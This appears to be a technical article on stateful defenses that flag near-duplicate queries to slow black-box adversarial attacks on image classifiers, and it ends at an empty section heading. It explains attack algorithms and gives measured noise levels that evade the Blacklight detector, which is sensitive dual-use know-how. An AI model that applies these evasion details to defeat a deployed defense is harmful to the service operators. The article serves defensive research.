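# How stateful query-buffer defenses slow black-box adversarial attacks

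## How a black-box attack searches by querying a model

A stateful query-buffer defense protects a machine-learning model that outsiders can use but not inspect, such as an image classifier behind a paid web service. The defender stores recent queries in a query buffer and compares each new query with them. If a new query is nearly the same as an old one, the defender flags it and may refuse to answer or close the sender's account. The defense is meant to hinder attackers who send thousands of slightly different versions of one input and use the answers to learn how to make the model err. How much it slows them depends on what they need the answers for.

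What they are after is an adversarial example: an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one, yet that the model misclassifies. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the case of a network that recognizes a tiger cat in a photograph and, after a slight change to the pixels, outputs "bus". In symbols, let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct class and $f(x)$ the label that the model assigns. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

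$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change an attack may make to the input. Researchers mostly measure the change by either the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, or the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance over all pixel values. A common setting is $\varepsilon = 0.05$ under $\ell_\infty$ with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so no pixel value may change by more than a twentieth of its range. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

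An attacker with a copy of the model (white-box access) can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the probability of a wrong class fastest, and follow it. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. In a score-based attack, the output includes the model's class probabilities. In a decision-based attack, it is only the predicted label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, consider this the most practical case. In both kinds of attack, the number of queries the attacker can make is limited, and this limit is called the query budget. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, a stateful defense that compares compact codes of images, capped every attack in their tests at 100,000 queries.

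### Three operations

Without the gradient, the attacker has to find a useful direction by trial. Most attacks combine three operations. They estimate a direction by querying many points close to the current image to see how the model's output changes, take a step in that direction, and locate the decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of all images where the label changes. To locate the boundary, the attacker takes one correctly classified image and one misclassified image, queries the point halfway between them, replaces the image on the same side of the boundary with that midpoint, and repeats. Each query halves the interval between the two images, so twenty queries narrow it to about a millionth of its original length.

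In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) describe the usual decision-based attack as a loop over these operations: reach the boundary, estimate the gradient there, and update the image. They also note that people trying to strip hidden watermarks from images by querying a watermark detector were already using these operations in 1997. A score-based attack can usually skip the halving, because the probabilities show after each query whether the image has moved closer to an error.

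### NES: a direction from scores

The score-based attack of Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, takes its name from natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimizing a function without its gradient. The attacker draws random noise vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, adds a small multiple $\sigma$ of each to the current image, subtracts the same multiple in a second query, and computes

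$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i) \bigr)\, u_i ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the class the attacker wants. The bracket is a finite difference. For small $\sigma$ it comes close to $2\sigma$ times the slope of $P$ along $u_i$, so each noise vector enters the sum with a weight equal to the slope in its own direction. Over many random vectors the sideways parts cancel and what remains points along the gradient. The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount up or down, according to the sign of $\hat g$, trims the result back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and starts again from there.

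Estimating a single gradient pixel by pixel, with one finite difference for each pixel value, would take 536,406 queries for a color image 299 pixels square. Ilyas and colleagues instead used a rough estimate from 50 queries for each step and took many steps. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their median targeted attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

Their sampling radius $\sigma$, the distance from the current image at which the attacker places the queries for an estimate, was 0.001. Noise of that size changes a typical pixel value by about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Attackers prefer a small radius because a finite difference gives the slope at a point only if $P$ is nearly straight between the two queries. The wider the gap, the more the curvature of $P$ distorts the estimate.

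NES also has a decision-based variant for models that don't return a probability. The attacker queries many randomly perturbed copies of the image and uses how often the target label appears as a substitute. Each score now takes fifty queries instead of one, and the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

### The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump: labels alone

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary attack works backwards, starting from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise or a photograph from the target class, and moving it toward the original while keeping the wrong label. In each round, the attacker makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant, then takes a small step inward. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise returns to the old one. The attacker also uses the labels to adjust the length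 of the moves. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all random sideways moves should keep the wrong label, so if far fewer do, the moves are too long for the local shape of the boundary. Apart from this adjustment, the attacker learns nothing from a rejected move, so the attack needs many queries. On an ImageNet model, it took an average of 1.2 million queries over 20 images to finish, though the perturbation became hard to see long before that.

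HopSkipJump puts the rejected moves to use. A round begins with repeated halving, which brings the attacker to a point $x_t$ almost exactly on the boundary. There the attacker queries a small cloud of $B$ points and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b ,$$

in which the $u_b$ are random vectors of length one, $\delta$ is the sampling radius, and $\phi$ equals $+1$ if the model misclassifies the point and $-1$ if it does not. Vectors that led to a wrong label count for their direction and the others count against it. The attacker then steps along $\hat g$, cutting the step in half until it lands on a misclassified image, and goes back to the boundary by another round of halving.

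This estimate works only at the boundary. If $x_t$ lies much farther from it than $\delta$, almost every point in the cloud gets the same label, so the random vectors all get the same sign and their sum has no particular direction. The halving must therefore be very fine, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tied its precision to the sampling radius $\delta$, which they set to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. A color image 224 pixels square has 150,528 pixel values, so each query in the cloud is about 1/150,000 as far from the boundary point as the adversarial image is from the original. By their formula for the $\ell_2$ version, the halving at that image size takes about 26 queries a round. The cloud takes 100 queries in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number. Their maximum of 25,000 queries allows roughly fifty rounds,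 with more than nine tenths of the queries used for the clouds.

After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, HopSkipJump had reduced the median $\ell_2$ distance to 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary attack. Later work questioned whether the halving needs to be so fine, or is needed at all. *ADBA* (2024) drops the precise search for the boundary and compares two directions at the same approximate distance. If only one direction makes the model err, the attacker keeps that one.

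### Square and SurFree: random changes without an estimate

Two further attacks use no queries to estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a score-based attack that tracks one number, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The image is misclassified once this number falls below zero. The $\ell_\infty$ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which shift the pixel values up or down by the whole perturbation budget. In each later round, the attacker picks a square patch at random, resets its pixels to the upper or lower limit the budget allows, and keeps the change only if the number falls. The patches start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. A failed try takes one query, whereas NES uses fifty before taking a step.

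In Square, the perturbation budget keeps every candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the original image, so no two candidates differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in any pixel value. Each new candidate also differs from the current image only inside one patch.

SurFree is decision-based. Maho and colleagues noticed that the adversarial image gets no closer to the original while an attacker is making queries for a gradient estimate, so the distance falls in steps with long plateaus between them. SurFree skips the estimate and uses those queries to try more directions. Suppose the current misclassified image lies at distance $D$ from the original. The attacker picks a random direction at right angles to the line between the two images, then moves the current image around the original toward that direction by an angle $\theta$ while shortening the distance to $D\cos\theta$. The points reachable this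 way lie on a circle whose diameter is the line between the two images. If the boundary is flat, this coupling of angle and distance gives the best chance that the new point is still misclassified. The attacker tries large angles before small ones, alternating between the two sides. Once a new point is misclassified, the attacker refines the angle by binary search. If no angle works, the attacker drops the direction and draws another.

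A successful swing of 30 degrees shortens the perturbation by 13 percent, and one of 10 degrees shortens it by 1.5 percent. Each swing also puts the new point $D\sin\theta$ away from the old one, which at 30 degrees is half the distance to the original. HopSkipJump's clouds of queries are tens of thousands of times tighter. SurFree's queries are close together only during the halving, so a defense that looks for near-repeats has far fewer to find in SurFree than in HopSkipJump.

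### What it means to converge, and to be slow

For the purpose of evaluating a defense, an attack converges if it finds a misclassified input within the perturbation budget before the query budget runs out. It has not converged if the misclassified image is still visibly different from the original, or if the attacker needs ten million queries but can make only a hundred thousand.

Mathematicians use the word for something else, and the papers on attacks contain theorems of that kind. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright consider the angle between two directions at the boundary point $x_t$: the line from the original image to $x_t$, and the gradient. When the two line up, no small move along the boundary brings the point closer to the original. Writing $r_t$ for the cosine of this angle after $t$ rounds, they prove that

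$$0 \le 1 - r_t \le c\, t^{\,q-1}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < q < 1,$$

for a constant $c$, so the misalignment vanishes as the rounds go on. The proof assumes that the attacker has the true gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a comparable result for a variant of their random search, in which the gradient of the loss at the best point so far shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

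Neither bound contains $\varepsilon$ or a query budget, and in practice a search can meet one sense of convergence without meeting the other. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump had not settled even after 25,000 queries, but within the first 1,000 it had found, for half the images, a misclassified version in which no pixel value had changed by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker who accepts a change of that size could have stopped searching on those images. A search can also settle at a local minimum outside the perturbation budget. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright warn that the targeted version of HopSkipJump, which starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, may get trapped in a bad local minimum. From here on, convergence means success within both the perturbation budget and the query budget.

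How much a defense slows an attack can be measured in several ways, most simply by the number of queries. If the defender refuses flagged queries, the attacker has to send more queries to make the same progress, and the attack fails once the total exceeds the query budget. With a budget of 100,000 queries, a defense that multiplies the required number by ten stops an attack that used to need 50,000 but only delays one that needed 5,000.

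An attack can also be measured by how long it takes. Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute when HopSkipJump appeared in 2019, so 100,000 queries would take less than an hour. A buffer can stretch this to days. Li and colleagues suggest that the defender empty the buffer every day or two, and an attacker may have to wait for that before sending another similar query.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) count accounts instead in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, which describes the earliest stateful defense discussed here. They close the attacker's account at every detection, so the number of detections before the attack succeeds is the number of accounts the attacker uses up. They assume that opening each account requires something, such as a fee or a valid phone number.

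Queries and accounts both cost an attacker money, but their prices vary. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial classifier, at which 100,000 queries cost $240. If accounts are expensive to open, a defense that bans them may cost the attacker more than one that forces the attacker to make more queries. Banning accounts has little effect on an attacker who already has a large stock of fake ones.

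### The case for stateful defenses

The argument that a query buffer can stop these searches combines reasoning from Chen, Carlini and Wagner and from Li and colleagues. It has four premises:

1. A similarity test separates attack queries from honest ones.
2. A flagged query gives the attacker nothing usable.
3. The search needs answers to closely spaced queries.
4. More widely spaced queries cannot replace them within the query budget.

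The attack does not converge if four premises all hold: the search requires queries that are close together, the test detects them, the attacker learns nothing from detected queries, and spreading the queries out uses up the query budget before the search is done. The conclusion follows from these premises, so any dispute has to be about the premises themselves, and calculation or experiment can test each one.

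Some early evidence supports the similarity test. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary photographs. However, they drew those pairs at random from the dataset, whereas customers of a real service may well send the same picture twice.

They also make a stronger claim, that near-duplicates are an invariant of black-box attacks, because the final image has to lie within the perturbation budget of the original and so the attacker must at some point submit at least two images that are nearly alike. This does not quite follow, because the budget only limits how far the final image can be from the original, which the attacker may never have submitted. An attacker who guessed the right perturbation on the first try would succeed without submitting any near-duplicates. The search fills the buffer with near-duplicates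 because the attacker does not know the right perturbation and has to query nearby images to find it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the search needs closely spaced queries.

That claim is well founded for gradient estimates because, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner argue, an NES estimate is accurate only if the queries lie within a small distance of each other. The claim is weaker for SurFree, whose trial moves can cover half the distance to the original. NES used a sampling radius of 0.001, but it did so in an undefended setting where a small radius carried no penalty, so we can't tell from that choice how large the radius could have been.

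How useful a flagged query is to the attacker depends on how the defender responds. Li and colleagues withhold the model's answer. A defender can instead close the account, which makes the attack harder to continue, but the attacker keeps every answer already received and can resume from a new account.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a substitute model to which they have full access and sends the target only the finished image, hoping that both models make the same mistake. The attacker does not search at the target, so there is no run of similar queries for the buffer to catch. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their method cannot detect such an attack, and propose pairing it with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on adversarial examples made on several other models. Many transferred examples fail on the target,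 especially targeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on a commercial classifier in which 18 percent of the targeted examples transferred. Some attackers do query the target to train the substitute, but they use the answers as training data and refine the adversarial image elsewhere. Li and colleagues also treat substitute-model attacks as a separate threat that needs its own defense.

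## When two queries count as near-duplicates

A stateful defense needs a test that lets honest queries through and catches those from an attacker's search. The published detectors convert each incoming image $x$ into a compact code $E(x)$ and compare codes instead of images. The detectors differ in how they compute the code and in how many stored queries must be close before a new one counts as a near-duplicate.

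A defender could also store the images and compare their pixels. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one image with a million earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner add that storing images puts customers' privacy at risk, and that pixel distance is easy to evade. Slightly shifting or rotating an image changes nearly every pixel value, even though the image looks the same.

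### The 2019 detector: a learned encoder

Chen, Carlini and Wagner train a neural network, the encoder, to produce the code. They start from a small CIFAR-10 classifier, replace its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and continue training on pairs of images. In a positive pair, the second image is an altered copy of the first, for example rotated, cropped or brightened. In a negative pair, the two images are different pictures. If $e_i, e_p$ are the codes of a positive pair and $e_j, e_n$ those of a negative pair, training minimizes

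$$L = \|e_i - e_p\|_2^2 + \max\bigl(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|_2^2\bigr).$$

The first term pulls the codes of the positive pair together. The second term pushes the codes of the negative pair apart until the distance between them reaches $m$ (set to $\sqrt{10}$), beyond which the term is zero.

For each new query, the defender finds the 50 nearest codes among the same user's stored queries and flags the query if the average distance to them is too small:

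$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \|E(x) - E(x_j)\|_2 < \tau .$$

To set the threshold $\tau$, Chen, Carlini and Wagner treated the whole CIFAR-10 training set as a stream of benign queries and chose the value that would flag 0.1 percent of it. They averaged over 50 neighbors as a compromise. Using more neighbors allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain levels off at around 50, and the detector can't flag anything until it has stored as many queries as it averages over.

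The detector averages the distances to a query's 50 nearest neighbors. A customer who sends the same photograph ten times will probably pass, because the other 40 neighbors are still far away. An attacker passes only until the buffer holds 50 attack queries. In the 2019 tests, an unmodified NES attack took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, or one for every 51 queries. The defender empties the buffer after each detection, so the detector can't flag more than one query in 51. This is why it flagged less than 2 percent of attack queries when Li and colleagues tested it in 2020.

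Chen, Carlini and Wagner also ran the detector with plain pixel distance in place of the encoder. At the same false-positive rate, the pixel threshold was an $\ell_2$ distance of 5.07, or a typical difference of 23 grey levels in each pixel value. They then disguised the queries of an NES attack by altering each image before sending it. When the alterations averaged 2.32, well below the threshold, the two versions performed equally well. When they averaged 5.10, just above it, the pixel version made 60 detections of an attack disguised by brightness changes before the attack succeeded, and the encoder version made 481. The encoder clearly helps against such changes, but it had an advantage in this test because its training pairs contained the same kinds of alteration.

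### Blacklight: hashes of pixel windows

Li and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to compare each query with those of all users, so that an attacker would gain nothing by opening more accounts. Blacklight has no trained encoder. It computes a fingerprint from the pixel values in four steps:

1. Divide the brightness scale from 0 to 255 into bins 50 levels wide, and keep only the bin that each pixel value falls into. This step is called quantization, and it removes any change too small to move a value into another bin.
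2. Write the rows of the image one after another as a single list, and slide a window along the list one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so a window of 20 values has $3{,}072 - 20 + 1 = 3{,}053$ positions.
3. Apply a hash function to the contents of each window, together with a secret random value called a salt. The result is a number that looks random. The same contents always produce the same number, and a change to a single value produces an unrelated one.
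4. Sort the 3,053 hashes and keep the top 50 in numerical order.

Because the hashes look random, the last step effectively picks 50 windows at random. But the choice depends only on what the windows contain, so two images that share most of their windows get mostly the same fingerprint. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes also appear in any one stored query's fingerprint. The salt keeps an attacker from working out which windows will be picked. A million fingerprints fit into about 2 GB. Because the defender looks up matches by hash, the search takes about the same few milliseconds whether the buffer holds a thousand queries or a hundred thousand.

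Blacklight needs only one stored near-duplicate to flag a query, so it reacts much sooner than the 2019 detector. In the 2020 tests, it flagged most attacks by their seventh query and caught at least 95 percent of their queries. The exception was the Boundary attack, which made 19 to 48 queries before the first flag and had 62 to 95 percent of its queries caught, depending on the dataset.

### How much change a fingerprint tolerates

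The detection radius is the smallest change to a stored query that gets past the test. A simplified calculation gives a first estimate of Blacklight's radius for random noise.

A window's hash stays the same only if none of its 20 values moves into another bin. If each pixel value changes bins independently with probability $c$, the hash stays the same with probability $(1-c)^{20}$. Since $0.966^{20}$ is about 0.5, about half of the hashes change when $c$ is 3.4 percent. Changing about 105 of the 3,072 values is therefore enough to change half of the hashes, because each value belongs to as many as 20 windows and changes the hash of each.

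Next, suppose that a pixel value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin. Noise of size $|\delta|$ then carries it over an edge with probability $|\delta|/50$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $|\delta|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\,\sigma$, so

$$c \approx \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{50}, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{0.034 \times 50}{0.8} \approx 2.1 \text{ grey levels},$$

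which is 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues use a window of 50 values. There 1.4 percent of the values are enough to change half of the hashes, and the noise comes to 0.9 grey levels, or 0.0034.

The radius has a soft edge. If $D$ of an image's $N$ hashes change, the probability of a flag is, by a theorem of Li and colleagues, at most

$$Q^+(D) = \sum_{k=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}} .$$

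The chance that two queries match is the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly drawn hashes are among the unchanged ones. For CIFAR-10, it is about 90 percent when two fifths of the hashes change, 44 percent when half do, and 6 percent when three fifths do. This drop occurs as noise increases from 1.6 to 2.8 grey levels. A full buffer lets queries match at somewhat higher noise, because a query with a small chance of matching any one stored near-duplicate has many of them to match.

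When Li and colleagues ran Blacklight on CIFAR-10 queries, the measured detection rate followed this bound closely, which supports the step that predicts flags from changed hashes. The step that predicts changed hashes from noise depends on the two assumptions about pixel values and matches measurements less closely.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) ran attacks that first probe a detector to find how much noise gets past it. Against Blacklight, the Boundary attack arrived at Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.0 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. HopSkipJump, run with uniform noise, arrived at nearly the same standard deviations.

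The calculated and measured values differ partly because they are defined differently. An attacker needs to get past the test nearly every time, but the calculated 2.1 grey levels would do so only about half the time. For a detection rate of 1 percent, the calculation gives 3.2 grey levels for CIFAR-10, not far from the measured 4.0. For ImageNet it gives 1.3, less than a third of the measured value. The calculation also predicts that the longer window makes ImageNet fingerprints more fragile than CIFAR-10 fingerprints, but they turned out slightly less fragile.

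The independence assumption probably explains the discrepancy. Neighboring values in a photograph tend to be similar, so they also tend to lie at similar heights within their bins. Noise then pushes many values across a bin edge in one window and none in the next, so more windows stay the same than if the crossings were spread evenly. In the extreme case, all values in a window lie at the same height in their bins. The window then changes with probability $R/50$, where $R$ is the expected gap between the largest and smallest noise values in it. Half of the windows change at noise of 6.7 grey levels for a window of 20 values and 5.6 for a window of 50. Real photographs should fall between this extreme and full independence, and the measurements do.

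| Random noise, in grey levels | CIFAR-10 (window 20) | ImageNet (window 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the hashes change, values independent | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Half of the hashes change, values at the same height | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Noise that got past Blacklight, as measured by Lee and colleagues | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Earlier detection curves suggest the same. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) added varying amounts of Gaussian noise to 100 images and recorded how often Blacklight flagged the results at different thresholds. On ImageNet, detection rates fell once the noise exceeded 0.01 (about 2.6 grey levels), roughly three times the simple estimate of 0.0034.

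Ordinary attacks fall well inside the radius even at the low estimate. NES generates its queries by adding noise of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level. Under the independence assumption, two queries from the same gradient estimate would still share about 45 of 50 hashes on CIFAR-10 and about 37 on ImageNet, so Blacklight should flag nearly all of them. In the 2020 tests, its coverage of NES was 98.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97.6 percent on ImageNet.

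How much an image can change and still count as a near-duplicate depends on the kind of change. The hashes don't record a window's position, so shifting the whole image down by one row leaves almost every window intact, even though the pixel distance can be large. Rotating or resizing the image recomputes the pixel values, which changes many more windows.

The defender can widen the radius by using broader bins or requiring fewer matching hashes. Widening the bins from 50 levels to 80 raises the simple estimate in proportion, from 2.1 to 3.4 grey levels. Keeping the 50-level bins but lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raises the estimate to about 3.7. Either change also makes images from honest users more likely to match each other.

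### PIHA and AdvQDet: codes that ignore more

Two later detectors are designed to ignore more kinds of change. PIHA, which Choi, Shin and Choi published in 2023, uses a perceptual hash, a code designed to stay the same when a picture looks the same. According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA first blurs the image slightly and converts it to hue, saturation and brightness. It keeps only the hue and adds up the hue values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. It then computes a local binary pattern, which records which of each block's neighbors have higher totals and which have lower ones. The detector compares two codes by counting the positions at which they differ.

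Each step discards information that an attacker might vary. Adding the same amount to a pixel's red, green and blue values leaves its hue unchanged, so a uniform brightness change hardly affects the code. Summing over 49 pixels averages out independent noise, which shrinks by a factor of seven relative to the total. The pattern keeps only the order of the totals, so small shifts in their size have no effect unless two neighbors are nearly equal. Hooda and colleagues found that PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on 32-by-32-pixel images, but on ImageNet, noise above 0.01 made both methods perform worse.

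*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returns to a learned encoder, with two changes from the 2019 design. First, it starts with CLIP, a large image encoder already trained on a wide range of pictures, and adapts it by training a small set of extra inputs that accompany every image. Second, it adds a harder kind of training pair. The encoder must give similar codes to two altered copies of one photograph, and also to adversarial versions of those copies. This is meant to make the encoder itself harder for an attacker to fool.

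AdvQDet compares each query with the stored queries of all users and flags it if a single one is similar enough:

$$\max_{k}\; \mathrm{sim}\bigl(E(x), E(x_k)\bigr) > \mu ,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two codes. Across seven attacks and five datasets, Wang and colleagues report an average detection rate of 97 percent within three queries and 99 percent within five, compared with less than 50 percent for the best earlier detector under the same limits. These figures count attacks that the detector flags at least once, so they don't give its coverage.

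The more kinds of change any of these codes ignores, the more honest pictures fall within its radius. An encoder, for example, is trained to place rotated, cropped and brightened copies of a photograph close together because attackers can send such copies, but honest customers send them too.

### Attack queries and unrelated photographs

Chance matches between unrelated pictures are the easier part of the premise to test. The 20- to 380-fold gap that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet compares two averages, but a false positive depends on the closest image in the buffer. If two unrelated pictures match with a small probability $p$, a new query matches at least one of $n$ stored queries with a probability of roughly $np$. With ten million stored queries, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent requires a $p$ of about one in ten billion.

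Hooda and colleagues derive a limit on how well any such test can work. Assume that the code never shrinks distances between images by more than a factor $K_L$ or stretches them by more than $K_U$, so that

$$K_L\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \|E(x_1) - E(x_2)\| \le K_U\|x_1 - x_2\| ,$$

and that the defender flags a pair if their codes are within $\tau$. An attack query $x + \delta$ can match the stored image $x$ only if $\|\delta\| \le \tau/K_L$. Two honest images always match if they are within $\tau/K_U$ of each other. If $M$ is the average distance between honest images, then by Markov's inequality the share of honest pairs farther apart than $\tau/K_U$ is at most $M K_U/\tau$. A false-positive rate of $\alpha_{fp}$ therefore forces $\tau \le K_U M/(1-\alpha_{fp})$, and the detection rate obeys

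$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\left[\, \|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}} \right].$$

A stricter limit on false positives lowers the right-hand side, and with it the maximum detection rate. But the bound is loose, because it begins to restrict detection only when the noise is about as large as the average distance between unrelated photographs, and attack queries are at least 20 times closer together than that. For these attacks, the formula would allow perfect detection with no false positives. Its false-positive rate also applies to a single pair of images, whereas a real buffer involves millions of pairs.

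The measurements are more informative than the bound. Hooda and colleagues computed false positives on up to a million images and found that, for both Blacklight and PIHA, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives. This trade-off worsened as the attack queries became noisier.

Li and colleagues found a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for Blacklight's default threshold of 25 matching hashes, and 0.74 percent on CIFAR-10 for a threshold of 15. Their test sets contained between 10,000 and 50,000 images, far fewer than a busy service would store in a day. Lee and colleagues later ran default Blacklight on 100 sequences of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, and it raised an alarm on 18 of the sequences. If one flagged query was enough to count as an alarm, that is at least 18 false positives in 5,000 queries, or 0.36 percent, even with very few stored images to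 match. The same test on CIFAR-10 produced no alarms.

Plain backgrounds may be part of the explanation, because a window that falls entirely on a black or white area has the same contents in unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues had already lengthened the window to 50 values for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a black background.

Even at these low rates, a large service would flag many honest queries. Li and colleagues estimate that such a service receives millions or tens of millions of queries a day. With ten million honest queries a day, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent, between the two they measured, would flag 20,000 a day, or about 14 a minute. In their tests, the median NES attack on an undefended ImageNet model took about 10,000 queries. On a day with one such attack, about two-thirds of the flagged queries would come from honest customers, even if the detector caught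 every attack query. If the false positives were spread evenly, a customer who sends 100 queries a day would have at least one flagged on nearly one day in five.

### Video frames, bursts and repeated uploads

Those figures come from unrelated pictures. Lee and colleagues also tested sequences of similar ones, using stills from surveillance cameras, where the background barely changes between frames. They again made 100 sequences of 50 images and compared them with 100 sequences of the same length from five attacks. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 attack sequences. It also flagged all 100 camera sequences at CIFAR-10's image size and 96 of 100 at ImageNet's, so it barely distinguished the attacks from ordinary camera footage.

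In a second experiment, the researchers mixed 5,000 ordinary images with 2,000 camera stills and the opening queries of an attack. On average, default Blacklight wrongly flagged 31 percent of the honest queries in the CIFAR-10 version and 42 percent in the ImageNet version, and most of those were stills. Since stills made up 29 percent of the honest traffic, Blacklight must have flagged nearly all of them in at least some runs. The researchers chose the proportion of stills, so these rates would not carry over to another service. But if only 1 percent of ten million daily queries were stills like these, they could produce up to 100,000 flags a day, five times as many as the 0.2 percent rate produces.

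When someone uploads an exact copy of a stored image, it has the same fingerprint, so all 50 hashes match. The defender can safely exempt exact copies, because a deterministic model would only repeat its earlier answer. A copy saved at a different compression level is harder to exempt. Its pixel values differ slightly from the original's, as an attack query's would, and the fingerprint doesn't show whether compression or an attacker caused the difference.

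Photographs taken in a quick burst should vary more. With the camera on a tripod and a still subject, the frames differ mainly by sensor noise, and they probably match if the noise is only a grey level or two. If a handheld camera moves, the differences can be much larger, and some frames will fall outside the radius. A learned encoder trained to ignore small shifts and rotations would be more likely to match those frames too.

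Defenses also differ in whose queries they compare. Blacklight, PIHA and AdvQDet keep one buffer for all users, so two strangers who upload the same news photograph can trigger a flag. The 2019 detector avoids this problem by keeping a separate buffer for each user, but an attacker can spread a search over several accounts to keep each buffer from filling up. Even with separate buffers, the owner of a surveillance camera could fill one with 50 similar frames in under a minute and lose the account on the next frame.

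Adjusting the test can reduce false positives, but the test then misses attacks. Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight for the best overall accuracy on their mixture of sequences, which led to narrower bins. The tuned version flagged none of the camera or random sequences, but it caught only 53 of the 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. A defender who expects attackers to add noise would have to move the settings the other way and accept more false positives. Lee and colleagues instead keep a broad similarity test and add a second check on the model's answers over a whole run of similar queries. In the same experiment, their method caught all 100 attack sequences on both datasets and raised no false alarms.

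## What an attacker loses when a query is flagged

A flag hinders an attacker only through what the defender does next. The second premise of the argument for these defenses is that a flagged query gives the attacker nothing usable. Whether that is true depends on two design choices. The first is whether the defender bans the account, refuses the query or returns a false answer. The second is whether the defender keeps one buffer per account or a single global buffer for all users.

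### Banning the account

When the 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues flags a query, the defender closes the account. The attacker loses the account but keeps all the progress made so far, and resumes the search from a new account with an empty buffer. Since the detector can flag at most one query in 51, each account gives the attacker 50 answers.

An attack should therefore use up about one account for every 51 queries it needs. In the 2019 tests, this ratio held for both the Boundary attack and label-only NES. Boundary took 14,720 queries on average, which is about 289 sets of 51, and Chen and colleagues counted 288 detections. The detector flagged both attacks nearly every time it could, so a more sensitive similarity test would hardly have raised the count.

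Whether 288 accounts are a serious expense depends on the price of each. Google charged $1.50 per thousand queries for its image service in 2019, so 51 queries would cost less than eight cents. If each account cost only a dollar, the attacker would spend 13 times as much on accounts as on queries.

Attackers now need far fewer accounts, because their searches are shorter. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six standard attacks against the 2019 detector, moving to a new account after each ban. Every attack succeeded in at least 98 percent of its runs. HopSkipJump needed the most accounts, 21 on average, while SurFree needed three and Square two. These numbers include one account used to find out how the defense responds. The attacks still used close to one account per 50 queries, but NES finished in 861 queries and Boundary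 in 680. Both had an easier task than in 2019, since this version of NES had access to scores and any wrong label counted as success for this version of Boundary.

The defender can also delay the ban to hide which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues consider waiting until the account's query count reaches the next power of two. An attack flagged at its 51st query would then continue to its 64th, so the attacker would need about a fifth fewer accounts. At worst, when the flag comes just after a power of two, the delay nearly doubles the number of queries per account. They also propose a finer schedule that sets each possible banning point at a query count 10 percent higher than the last, which gives the attacker at most 10 percent more queries.

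Banning accounts over flagged queries harms honest customers. At the 2019 detector's false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an honest customer would lose an account about once every thousand queries. If the defender refused flagged queries instead, they would lose only one answer in a thousand. With a global buffer, someone could be banned for uploading a picture that a stranger had sent earlier.

### Refusing the query

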